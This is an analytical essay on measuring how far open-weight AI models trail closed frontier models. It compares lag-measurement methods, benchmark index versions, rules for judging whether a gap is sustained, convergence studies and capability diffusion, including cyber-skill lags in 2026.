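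These clocks can give longer lags than matching does from the same scores. Suppose a new model raises the best open score from 20% to 40%. One closed model had passed 25% ten months earlier, another 30% eight months earlier, a third 35% five months earlier and a fourth 40% four months earlier. Matching compares the new model only with the closed model that first reached 40%, so it gives a lag of four months, which is how far behind the new model is. The clocks record all four lags, and their average of 6.75 months is how long the gaps lasted, on average, before the new model closed them.

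The difference between private and public tests probably does reflect some training towards public ones. But several other things could lengthen the private lags:

- People who run private tests often avoid the Chinese developers' own services, to keep the questions secret, and use outside hosts, which can lower an open model's score.
- Some closed developers may have seen private questions. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI questions pass through the developers' services when somebody tests a closed model.
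- All three tests in the study's reasoning category, which had the longest lags, were private. The long lags could therefore be due to secrecy, to the subject or to both.

Missing results are another problem, because few benchmarks cover every model. If nobody tests the first open model that could have passed a mark, the measured lag extends until a later one passes it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each recorded model was plausibly the first, and excluded cases where an untested model would probably have changed the result. They sometimes overruled it, always to keep more data. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a mark early through luck.

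So 8 to 10 months may overestimate the lag even on the private tests. The researchers still suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and may care less about benchmark scores. They call this speculation, and they can't test it with their data.

### The lag on release day and afterwards

Raschka uses matching, but reports the lag both on the day a model's weights are released and on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 days on the later date. The first figure measures how close Moonshot came to the closed frontier at release, and the second measures how far open-weight models trailed it in December.

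The lag is shortest on the day a new best open model comes out. Suppose one comes out every four months, and each is two months behind on release. The lag then grows from two months to six before the next release brings it back to two. Averaging the lag on release days gives two months, while averaging it over every day, as Epoch AI did in May, gives four.

Comparing release-day lags can also exaggerate the difference between two open models. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November, a difference of 111 days. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind and Kimi was 93, a difference of 84 days. Using the same date for both is fairer because Kimi's release-day lag leaves out the four weeks between its release and Ergo's.

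### The same rule on two indices

The choice of index can change the lag more than the choice of method can. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September scores gives very different lags.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
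|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

The Artificial Analysis figure for R1 is Raschka's 130 days on the Progress Index, and the other three are yaroslavvb's.

On the Intelligence Index, V4 Pro had the shortest lag of the 23 record-setting open models that yaroslavvb counted up to June 2026. On the ECI, it was 8.5 months behind, which is more than twice V3's lag and close to CAISI's estimate of eight months. Even if its true ECI were at the top of its 90% interval, V4 Pro would be about five months behind.

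Part of the disagreement about older models may come from yaroslavvb's use of the June 2026 version of the index for every date. That version consists of hard, recent tests, and yaroslavvb warns that the earliest models score so low on it that their order is unreliable. This can't explain why the two lags for V4 Pro differ, because that model was new at the time. The two indices use different benchmarks, and V4 Pro may have done better on the Intelligence Index's. A claim that open models are "two months behind" therefore needs to name the index as well as the method.

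### Looking back and looking forward

On some benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 passed score thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview became the first model to pass them. This delay can be treated as a backward-looking lag in January 2025, when R1 came out, because open models had reached a level that closed models had reached 4.3 months before. It can also be treated as a forward-looking lag in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, because open models then needed 4.3 months to catch up.

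The forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ considerably for the same pair of groups. In the May 2026 table, K2.6 was the first open-weight model to outscore GPT-5, 8.4 months after GPT-5 came out. The forward-looking lag in August 2025 was therefore 8.4 months. The backward-looking lag in April 2026 was 5.0 months. A network defender in August 2025 needed to know the forward-looking lag, but nobody could have measured it until K2.6 came out.

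Averaging only the waits that have already ended makes a forward-looking lag look too short, because the slowest cases are still unfinished. Four closed models set records on the ECI between February and June 2026. By 1 September, open-weight models in Epoch AI's data had outscored only one of them, so the average would omit the other three.

| Closed model | Released | Time until an open-weight model scored higher |
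|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | More than 5.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | More than 4.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | More than 2.8 months |

Kimi K3 ended the first wait, which lasted 5.3 months counting to the model's launch on 16 July, before its weights came out. An analyst who used only finished waits would report that open models catch up in 5.3 months, although GPT-5.4 Pro had already gone unmatched for longer than that. When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers count them as having survived at least as long as they were observed. An analyst can treat unfinished waits the same way.

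The forum study avoids this bias by reporting backward-looking lags. It dates each lag to when an open model closed the gap, so the latest figures don't depend on gaps that are still open. But if open models stop improving on a benchmark, they pass no new marks, and the benchmark adds no new lags to the average until they improve again. Daily matching shows such a stall immediately, because the lag grows every day.

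### When progress speeds up

A lag in months can shrink while the gap in score stays the same, because the lag also depends on how fast scores are rising. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress became roughly two to three times faster on three of four measures with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models. A gap of 8 points is a lag of 16 months at the first rate and about seven months at the second.

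A backward-looking lag takes a while to reflect a change in the leader's rate of progress. Suppose a leader gains 6 points a year and then speeds up to 14, while a follower stays 8 points behind throughout.

| Time since the speed-up | Gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 16 months |
| 3 months | 8 points | 12 months |
| 6 months | 8 points | 8 months |
| 7 months or more | 8 points | 6.9 months |

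The follower only kept pace with the leader, but someone who tracked only the lag would report that it had made up more than nine months. On the day of the speed-up, the follower was at a level the leader had reached 16 months earlier, but it would need only 6.9 months to reach the leader's level that day. A defender who used the backward-looking lag as a forecast would expect more than twice as much time as there was. If progress slowed instead, the forecast would be too short.

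Likewise, the gap in score can change while the lag stays constant. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 2 points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year and 4.7 points when it rises by 14. For users who care about the difference in what two models can do on the same day, a follower that stays four months behind while the frontier speeds up is falling further behind.

The rate also varies by task. The three measures that sped up mostly reflect programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, an analyst who converts a gap in legal or medical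 skill into months at 14 ECI points a year assumes that those skills improve as fast as coding and mathematics.

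## How long a gap must last to count as sustained

The gap between two frontiers changes only when one side releases a model that beats its own previous best, so a single reading depends on which side released last. Suppose a leader gains 6 points with a new model every three months, and a follower responds two months after each release with a model 4 points worse. The gap is then 10 points for two months and 4 points for one month, and the pattern repeats. Neither side is gaining on the other, but an analyst with a threshold of 7 points would find a material gap in two months out of three. If the follower responded within a week instead of two months, the average gap would fall from 8 points to about 4.5, although its models would be no better.

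Release dates also depend on decisions that have little to do with capability. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did poorly on alignment tests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026

From late July to late October 2026, Chinese companies released only their smaller and cheaper "Flash" models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of leading models. The commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that this lull led people to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading American models at 53.

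Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best model with released weights was 12 points behind Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis expected the gap to fall to 3 points when the weights came out, but it never did on this index because the index changed first. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Artificial Analysis) reports the model's score of 55 under version 4.3.2. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, on which K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

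| Date | Event | Index version | Best closed score | Gap to the best released weights | Gap if K3.1 Pro counts from its launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro as a service | 4.3.2 | 58 | 12 | 3 |
| 27 October | Artificial Analysis changes the index | 5.0 | 58 | 26 | 12 |
| 4 November | Moonshot releases the weights | 5.0 | 58 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | 5.0.1 | 65 | 19 | 19 |

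Artificial Analysis announced that the open-weight gap had widened from 3 points to 12 in version 5, but neither K3.1 Pro nor Opus 5.5 had changed. The new version replaced Humanity's Last Exam, on which Opus led by 9 points, with a refined set of its questions, on which Opus led by 31. It also added a test of scientific research tasks, on which Opus led by 25. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, those two tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points. Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work. K3.1 Pro was only 20 rating points behind Opus on that test, according to Franzen. The new version may well be the better measure, since 60% of it uses private questions or answers. In that case, the gap was already about 12 points on 23 October, and the 3-point reading was too low.

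Version changes had also moved scores earlier in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on 3 September, 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 23 October both models scored 53. Under a rule that counted the days of Fable 5.1's lead, the lead would have ended even though neither company had changed its model.

Artificial Analysis (2026) said on 4 September that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait. It released version 4.2 that day, then version 4.3 with two more test changes.

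Anyone who counts days on such an index should therefore use one version throughout. Raschka (2026) records the index version and collection date with each score in a gallery of model designs. Extending a new version backwards is harder. On 2 November, 87 of the gallery's models had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on version 5. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to provide a continuous scale.

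In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That fits K3.1 Pro's score of 46 to 47 against Opus 5.5's original 58. But the actual leader was Fable 5.2, which had been out for more than three weeks, and K3.1 Pro was 18 to 19 points behind it.

November is a fair test of duration rules because every score comes from version 5 or its minor update. If only released weights count, the gap was 26 points for three days, 12 points for five days and 19 points for the remaining 22 days.

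| Way of judging | Gap | Material at 10 points? | Material at 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on 3 November | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Snapshot on 4 November | 12 | Yes | No |
| Snapshot on 9 November | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Average for November | 18.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Every day for four weeks, judged on 30 November | At least 12 | Yes | No |

At a threshold of 15 points, the five days between the release of Kimi's weights and the release of Fable 5.2 restart the four-week count, which would then be complete on 6 December. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, may have come out shortly before Fable 5.2. That would have widened the gap by 2 points for some days without changing any conclusion. An analyst who had kept using version 4.3.2 would have found a gap of 3 points on 4 November, which isn't material at either threshold.

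### Five rules for duration

Let g(t) be the gap on day t, τ the threshold and L the length of a window in days. A definition can call the gap sustained under any of these rules:

- Every day: g(t) ≥ τ on each of the last L days.
- Share of days: g(t) ≥ τ on at least a fraction q of the last L days.
- Average: the mean of g(t) over the last L days is at least τ.
- Successive releases: g(t) ≥ τ on the day of each of the follower's last K record-setting releases.
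- Two thresholds: the analyst declares a gap when g(t) ≥ τ₁ and withdraws it only when g(t) < τ₂, where τ₂ is lower than τ₁.

Two invented histories show how the rules differ. In both, the gap has long been 2 points, the threshold is 10, and a release by the leader raises the gap to 14. In the first, the brief lead, the follower releases its next model after six weeks and permanently returns the gap to 2. In the second, the lasting lead, the follower releases its next model after eight weeks and cuts the gap to 8, but the leader restores it to 14 a week later, and this nine-week pattern repeats.

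| Rule | Brief lead | Lasting lead |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | False alarm at once | Declares at once, but withdraws every ninth week |
| Every day for 4 weeks | False alarm after 4 weeks | Declares after 4 weeks, but withdraws at each follower release |
| Every day for 12 weeks | No false alarm | Never declares |
| 75% of days in 12 weeks | No false alarm | Declares after 10 weeks |
| Average over 12 weeks | No false alarm | Declares after 8 weeks |
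| Follower's last two releases | No false alarm | Never declares |
| Declare at 12 points, withdraw below 6 | False alarm at once, which ends after 6 weeks | Declares at once and never withdraws |

The four-week daily rule does badly here because four weeks is shorter than the time the follower takes to respond. If responses come at random after an average wait of six weeks, the chance that none comes within four weeks is

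e^(−4/6) = 51%

so about half of the leads that the follower's next model would erase still pass the test. Requiring twelve weeks cuts the share to 14%, but then a single day below the threshold restarts the count, and a leader who is ahead nearly all the time may never qualify. A rival could even release an unfinished preview on the 27th day just to stop a 28-day clock.

Measuring the average gap or the share of days above a threshold allows for short interruptions. An average can give too much weight to a brief, very large gap. For example, a gap of 40 points for three weeks and 2 points for nine weeks averages 11.5 points. The share of days avoids this problem, but it counts a gap of 40 points the same as a gap of 10.

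Counting releases is the most direct way to test whether the follower's best effort can close the gap. But if the follower stops releasing models, a growing gap will never count as sustained under this rule.

Using one threshold to declare a gap and a lower one to withdraw it keeps the verdict from changing repeatedly when the gap hovers around a single number. This works better on an average than on daily readings. In the example, an analyst who declares a gap when the 12-week average reaches 10 points and withdraws it when the average drops below 6 would ignore the brief lead and recognise the lasting one after eight weeks. This is probably the best of the rules for general comparisons, provided the window is at least as long as the usual time between the follower's major releases. For the Chinese companies in 2026, that was about three months, so a four-week window could fall entirely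 between two flagship releases.

A network defender may still need the daily rule. If repairs take four weeks, the defender needs four weeks in which attackers can't download a model capable of the attack. A large average gap doesn't help if such a model is released after ten days. Attackers keep the weights they download, so the danger remains even after the leader's next release restores the gap.

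### Forecasts that depend on duration

In November 2026, FutureSearch forecast when OpenAI would release a "step change", meaning a model that leads on more than half of major benchmarks at the same time for at least four weeks after release. Fable 5.2 was already out by then, but GPT-6.2 Astra was not.

| Date | Probability that OpenAI has released such a model |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | 10% |
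| 15 June 2027 | 25% |
| 31 March 2028 | 50% |
| 31 December 2030 | 75% |

FutureSearch put its 90th percentile at "never". It expected OpenAI's models to keep improving and mentioned stronger unreleased ones. The main obstacle in its reasoning is the four-week condition, because leading companies release models every two to six weeks. A rival can end the lead without a better model overall. If the list has nine benchmarks and OpenAI leads on five, a rival only has to beat it on one of those five.

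A rough calculation shows that a duration clause can greatly lengthen the wait for a qualifying lead. Suppose each new OpenAI flagship has a 30% chance of leading on most benchmarks on its first day, and OpenAI releases one every three months. Without a duration clause, the average wait for a qualifying lead is about ten months. Now suppose the lead must last four weeks, rival releases come at random, and each one ends the lead. If rival releases come every six weeks on average, a lead lasts four weeks 51% of the time, and the average wait rises to about 20 months. If they come every two weeks, a lead lasts that long only 14% of the time, and the wait is about six years. The true effect is smaller, because many rival releases would not end the lead.

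The majority condition is hard to meet even for one day. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score but led on only three of the nine tests, and five other models split the remaining six. GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly do better. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it led on the science test and was second to Fable 5.2 on physics, factual knowledge and the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, so it would have needed to lead on four of the other five tests for a majority. FutureSearch may therefore slightly overstate the effect of the four-week condition.

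A lead on an overall index can last longer than a lead on a majority of separate tests. On 3 December, 24 days after its release, Fable 5.2 still had the highest score on the Progress Index that Raschka used. That was four days short of the four weeks that a question about first place on that index would have required. The step-change question also doesn't list the "major" benchmarks.

State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* has a looser duration clause. It predicts that a Chinese company will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard, which a single day in first place would satisfy. Under its additional criteria, the result should also cover broad capability and "remain visible after routine leaderboard updates", but the criteria don't specify a number of days or updates.

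That clause could have changed the ruling in the autumn episode. If K3.1 Pro had scored 59 on 23 October, it would have led the Intelligence Index, but the change to version 5 four days later would probably have put it well behind again. A judge who followed the short wording would have ruled that China had taken the lead, while one who followed the criteria would probably have ruled that it hadn't. Naming the index version and requiring first place for a fixed number of days would prevent this dispute.

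### Whether the gap is widening or closing

Open models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and Dborin extended a straight line through it to forecast that they would catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had barely changed, at just under five months. The second result was the better guide, since open models were still three months behind on the predicted day.

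Trend lines like this rest on less evidence than they seem to. A chart with a point for every day may have 730 points over two years, but the readings change only when a frontier moves. Suppose that eight record-setting open models come out at even intervals over two years, and that their lags vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 months. The standard error of the slope is then

2 / √3.43 = 1.1 months per year

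where 3.43 is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between the release dates and their midpoint. With so few points, the 95% interval extends 2.6 months per year to either side. The lag would have to shrink by more than five months over the two years before the analyst could be confident that it was shrinking at all. Treating 730 daily readings as independent would make the error look about eight times smaller.

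Comparing a snapshot with an average can also suggest a false trend. Mozilla reported an open-closed gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, and Epoch AI's average for January to May was 8. These figures could be presented as a drop of more than a third, but the gap on individual days in the spring was also sometimes well below or above 8.

An analyst can keep the same tests when checking whether a gap has lasted four weeks or three months, but tracking a trend since 2024 needs tests that separate the best models at both the start and the end of that period. SemiAnalysis changes its benchmarks between eras for this reason.

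*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) offers better evidence of convergence because it uses far more models. It covers Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the model in 10th place fell by 53%. The gaps to 20th and 50th place fell by 61% and 66%.

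Part of this may reflect the growing number of models. If a leaderboard grows from 100 models to 300 with a similar spread of quality, the 10th-best will tend to be closer to the best. Raman and colleagues also found 2.4 times as many developers within 100 points of the leader, so the crowding isn't only due to a few companies releasing many versions. But new developers were entering throughout, and the study doesn't separate open models from closed ones or Chinese developers from American ones. The field near the top became more crowded, but that could happen while the best open model or the best Chinese model stayed just as far behind.

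The study also measured catch-up directly in 12 developers with enough releases. It compared how far each had trailed its best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, with how much its next model improved there. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement (coefficient 0.48, standard error about 0.12), after controlling for each developer's usual progress in the category and general progress in each quarter. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Raman and colleagues concluded that noise alone did not explain the result. They had checked for the catch-up that would appear by chance, because a developer with an unluckily low rating tends to do better next time.

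Catch-up at this rate doesn't mean that the gap will close. In a simplified version of the process, the leader gains ℓ points in each round of releases, and the follower gains a share β of its current gap g. The next gap is

g_next = (1 − β) × g + ℓ

and it settles at ℓ/β. If β is 0.48 and the leader gains 10 points per round, the gap settles at about 21 points and stays there, however long the follower keeps catching up. The gap disappears only if the leader's gains shrink towards zero.

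Raman and colleagues prove a more general result with the same condition. Gaps vanish if developers keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are and if further investment eventually yields almost nothing. The researchers don't expect competition to guarantee this. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models, which gives little sign that the leaders' gains are running out.

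Some differences between developers also lasted for the whole period. Raman and colleagues examined 104 combinations of developer and category, after adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of them, the developer was relatively strong in all 11 quarters or relatively weak in all 11. Anthropic's models, for example, were always weaker in the English category than their overall level would suggest. If a coin toss decided whether a developer was relatively strong or weak each quarter, we would expect fewer than one of the 104 combinations to be this consistent. However, one model can stay on the leaderboard for several quarters and make its developer's results look more consistent.

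## Whether benchmark results can show that a capability has diffused

When the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it was only 1.1 months behind the closed frontier on the ECI. Near-frontier capability had therefore spread to the Chinese company that built the model and to anyone who wanted to download it. But SemiAnalysis writes that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". The small gap was good evidence that the capability was available, but poor evidence of how people used it.

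### Four kinds of diffusion

A capability can spread to open-weight models, to developers in other countries, to cheap hardware and into actual use, and each kind of spread needs its own evidence.

| Kind of diffusion | Evidence it needs | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| To open weights | A downloadable model that can do the task | 4 months behind on average, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| To other countries' developers | A model trained abroad without relying on the leader | About 6 months behind for China, June 2026 (CAISI) |
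| To cheap hardware | The same result on a stated machine or budget | Within a year on consumer graphics cards, August 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Into actual use | Records of who uses it, for what and with what result | Over 40 trillion tokens a day at one host of open models, August 2026 (SemiAnalysis) |

Benchmarks are most useful for open-weight models, because an evaluator can download the model and run it on the task. If the benchmark measures the right skill, a good score is nearly enough to show that the capability has diffused.

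A benchmark score is weaker evidence of what developers in other countries can build. CAISI's figure for China comes from GLM-5.2, which is also an open-weight model, so one release counts as evidence of both kinds of diffusion, access to a capability and the ability to build it. But people in France or Brazil can download GLM-5.2 even if no one there can build its successor. Even in China, developers may rely partly on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert judges that distillation helps Chinese companies but is "not a panacea". A company that depended on it could match each new American model and still fall behind if it lost access to them. Better evidence of independent ability would be several Chinese companies keeping pace after losing that access.

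Publishing a model's weights also doesn't mean that it can run on ordinary hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centres. Prices are easier to compare, and AISI compared them on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These prices are more informative than prices per token because they are for the same result, but they leave out the tasks on which the cheaper model sometimes failed.

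A benchmark can show only that a capability could be used, not whether people use it. The 40 trillion tokens come from Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers. According to SemiAnalysis, this is twice the volume of OpenAI's API, its service for software developers, at the end of March. That is a lot of use, but the two figures are months apart, and token counts don't distinguish sorting invoices from designing a drug. *Beyond the Binary* reports that five of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, but downloads are even weaker evidence because a model can be downloaded and never used.

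Public records can sometimes show use indirectly. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of records of software flaws. From January to October 2026, the records credited 10,326 different finders, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit. One would expect this if AI tools were spreading to newcomers, although few records name the tool used. Attacks did not come noticeably sooner after a flaw became public, so either attackers had not adopted the tools on a large scale or the records don't capture their use.

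### How the lag varies by domain

An average over domains may not describe any of them well. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 trailed the best American score on each test by an average of 15.2 points.

| Domain | Number of tests | GLM-5.2's average deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 1.5 points |
| Science | 2 | 6.3 points |
| Software engineering | 2 | 26.4 points |
| Cyber | 2 | 33.5 points |

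Every model in this comparison scored at least 95% on the mathematics tests, so their scores could differ by no more than five percentage points. The result still matters to a school that wants help with competition problems, because GLM-5.2 can solve nearly all of them.

GLM-5.2's deficit in points was largest in cyber, but its lag in months was shorter there than overall. CAISI found it similar overall to a model released six months earlier, and similar in cyber skills to one released only four months earlier. The cyber deficit was so large in points because closed models had just made unusually large gains, which left GLM-5.2 far below the newest of them even though it matched the best closed models of February.

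Epoch AI found the opposite order, reporting in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, compared with its overall average of four months for January to May. It measured how much earlier the closed frontier had been at the same score as GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI. According to jc-aiwiki, the index combined about 15 cyber benchmarks in June, using a modified version of the ECI's method. Some of the difference from four months may be due to the matching rule, since Epoch AI's overall average rises to six months when the open model's best estimate has to be higher. Epoch AI also measured a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning using photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

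In their November survey, Lbath and colleagues instead collected documented results on real software and rated each one for autonomy, from 0 to 5, and for how often the system's results held up. For each task, they recorded when any system first worked on a given target without human help and when an open-weight system first did so. The lag is the time between the two dates.

The lag for finding flaws and for confirming them was 9.9 months if most of a system's results had to be right, and 13.7 months if the system had to be about as accurate as an expert. The lags for fixing flaws and for checking the fixes were 9.5 and 11.8 months, but these are based on benchmark results or inference instead of documented use.

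Lbath and colleagues call their delays upper bounds, because each delay ends only after someone has built software around a model, used it and published the results. The open-weight result that ended the 13.7-month delay came in October 2026 and used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been available since April, so about six of those months passed after people could download the model. A similar delay on the closed side shortens the measured gap. The dates also depend on very few sources. Removing the earliest source at either end changes the 9.9-month delay for finding flaws to between 7.8 and 15.9 months, and could cut the 13.7-month delay to 5.0 months.

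The same survey also reports shorter lags. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models reached closed models' scores about eight months later. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, and did about as well in Anthropic's own comparison. Other evaluators' figures fall between these two. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured time horizons and found a lag of about 5.7 months. The best models' horizons had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could.

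| Source | What open models had to match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Success rate on 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI | Position on a scale fitted to cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Score on the Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Progress through long simulated operations | Just under 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
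| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use on real software, most results right | 10 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use on real software, expert accuracy | 14 months |

All eight figures concern cyber skills in 2026, and the longest lag is more than three times the shortest. The benchmark lags run from release to release, so they suit a defender who wants to know when attackers could first have downloaded a model this good. The documented-use lags are better for establishing when people had shown that an open model worked in practice.

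### Wider access and a lasting lead

A capability can keep spreading while the leader stays just as far ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f describes how efficiently money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms improve f over time, which has two effects.

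The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, including for the biggest spenders.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls tenfold every year. A company with $100 million has the capability now, a company with $1 million gets it in two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 gets it in four. By then the capability has spread widely. But the first company's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so it still has 10,000 times as much effective compute as the hobbyist.

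In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 outscored GPT-5 on the ECI, so open-weight models had reached GPT-5's general level of capability. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and closed models led by nearly 8 points. A capability has spread once other models reach a fixed level, but the gap is measured from the current leader, so a capability can spread while the gap remains large.

There is some evidence of both effects in language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that the compute needed to score 15% on a benchmark fell about 50-fold, while the share of frontier performance explained by greater compute rose from 77% to 88%. Small developers could therefore do more with little compute, but the best results depended even more on having a lot of it. A score of 15% is low, though, and the compute needed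 to reach a high score may not have fallen as fast.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and everyone else can catch up. A saturated benchmark can make the advantage appear to shrink even if the underlying skill has no ceiling.

Pilz and colleagues also point out that a small lead can matter a great deal in direct competition. If two firms trade against each other, the slightly faster one may take most of the profit, so only the leader may benefit from a capability that has spread almost completely.

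The basic model assumes that developers have only the capabilities they can train themselves. If a company publishes its weights, sells access to its system or has the weights stolen, other people get the capability much sooner, and the hobbyist in the example wouldn't have to wait four years.

### When the gap shrinks and grows at once

Pilz and colleagues leave open whether the gap will last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually almost catch up. Their argument starts from a formula for pretraining loss:

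loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the training compute. More compute reduces the first term but never the 1.7. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the removable loss that is left, so the improvements keep getting smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. The small developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the large one multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. For both, better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute per dollar by 3.92 every year. The gap in loss between their models grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero.

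All three researchers also worked on *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson and colleagues), which shows that the conclusion depends on the measure. Under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate falls in proportion to its removable loss. Suppose the chance of a mistake on each step of a job is one-hundredth of the removable loss, and a single mistake ruins the job. If this chance is ε, the longest job the model finishes at least half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The two developers then compare as follows.

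| Years | Gap in loss | Gap in success on a 100-step job | Longest job, small developer | Longest job, large developer | Gap in job length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.185 | 15 points | 235 steps | 630 steps | 395 steps |
| 10 | 0.088 | 8 points | 677 steps | 4,874 steps | 4,197 steps |
| 15 | 0.034 | 3 points | 1,953 steps | 37,685 steps | 35,732 steps |

Between years 5 and 15, the gap in loss shrinks by more than 80%, but the gap in job length grows about 90-fold. The small developer would therefore appear to catch up on a benchmark of 100-step jobs while falling far behind on a measure of job length, such as METR's time horizon.

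Either measure can be the right one, depending on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will always notice the difference. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger engine still helps someone who wants to beat other engines but adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat human players.

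Fogelson and colleagues also prove that if a measure has no upper limit and grows regularly, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). Squaring the compute, say from 10^25 to 10^50 operations, raises log(log C) by only 0.69.

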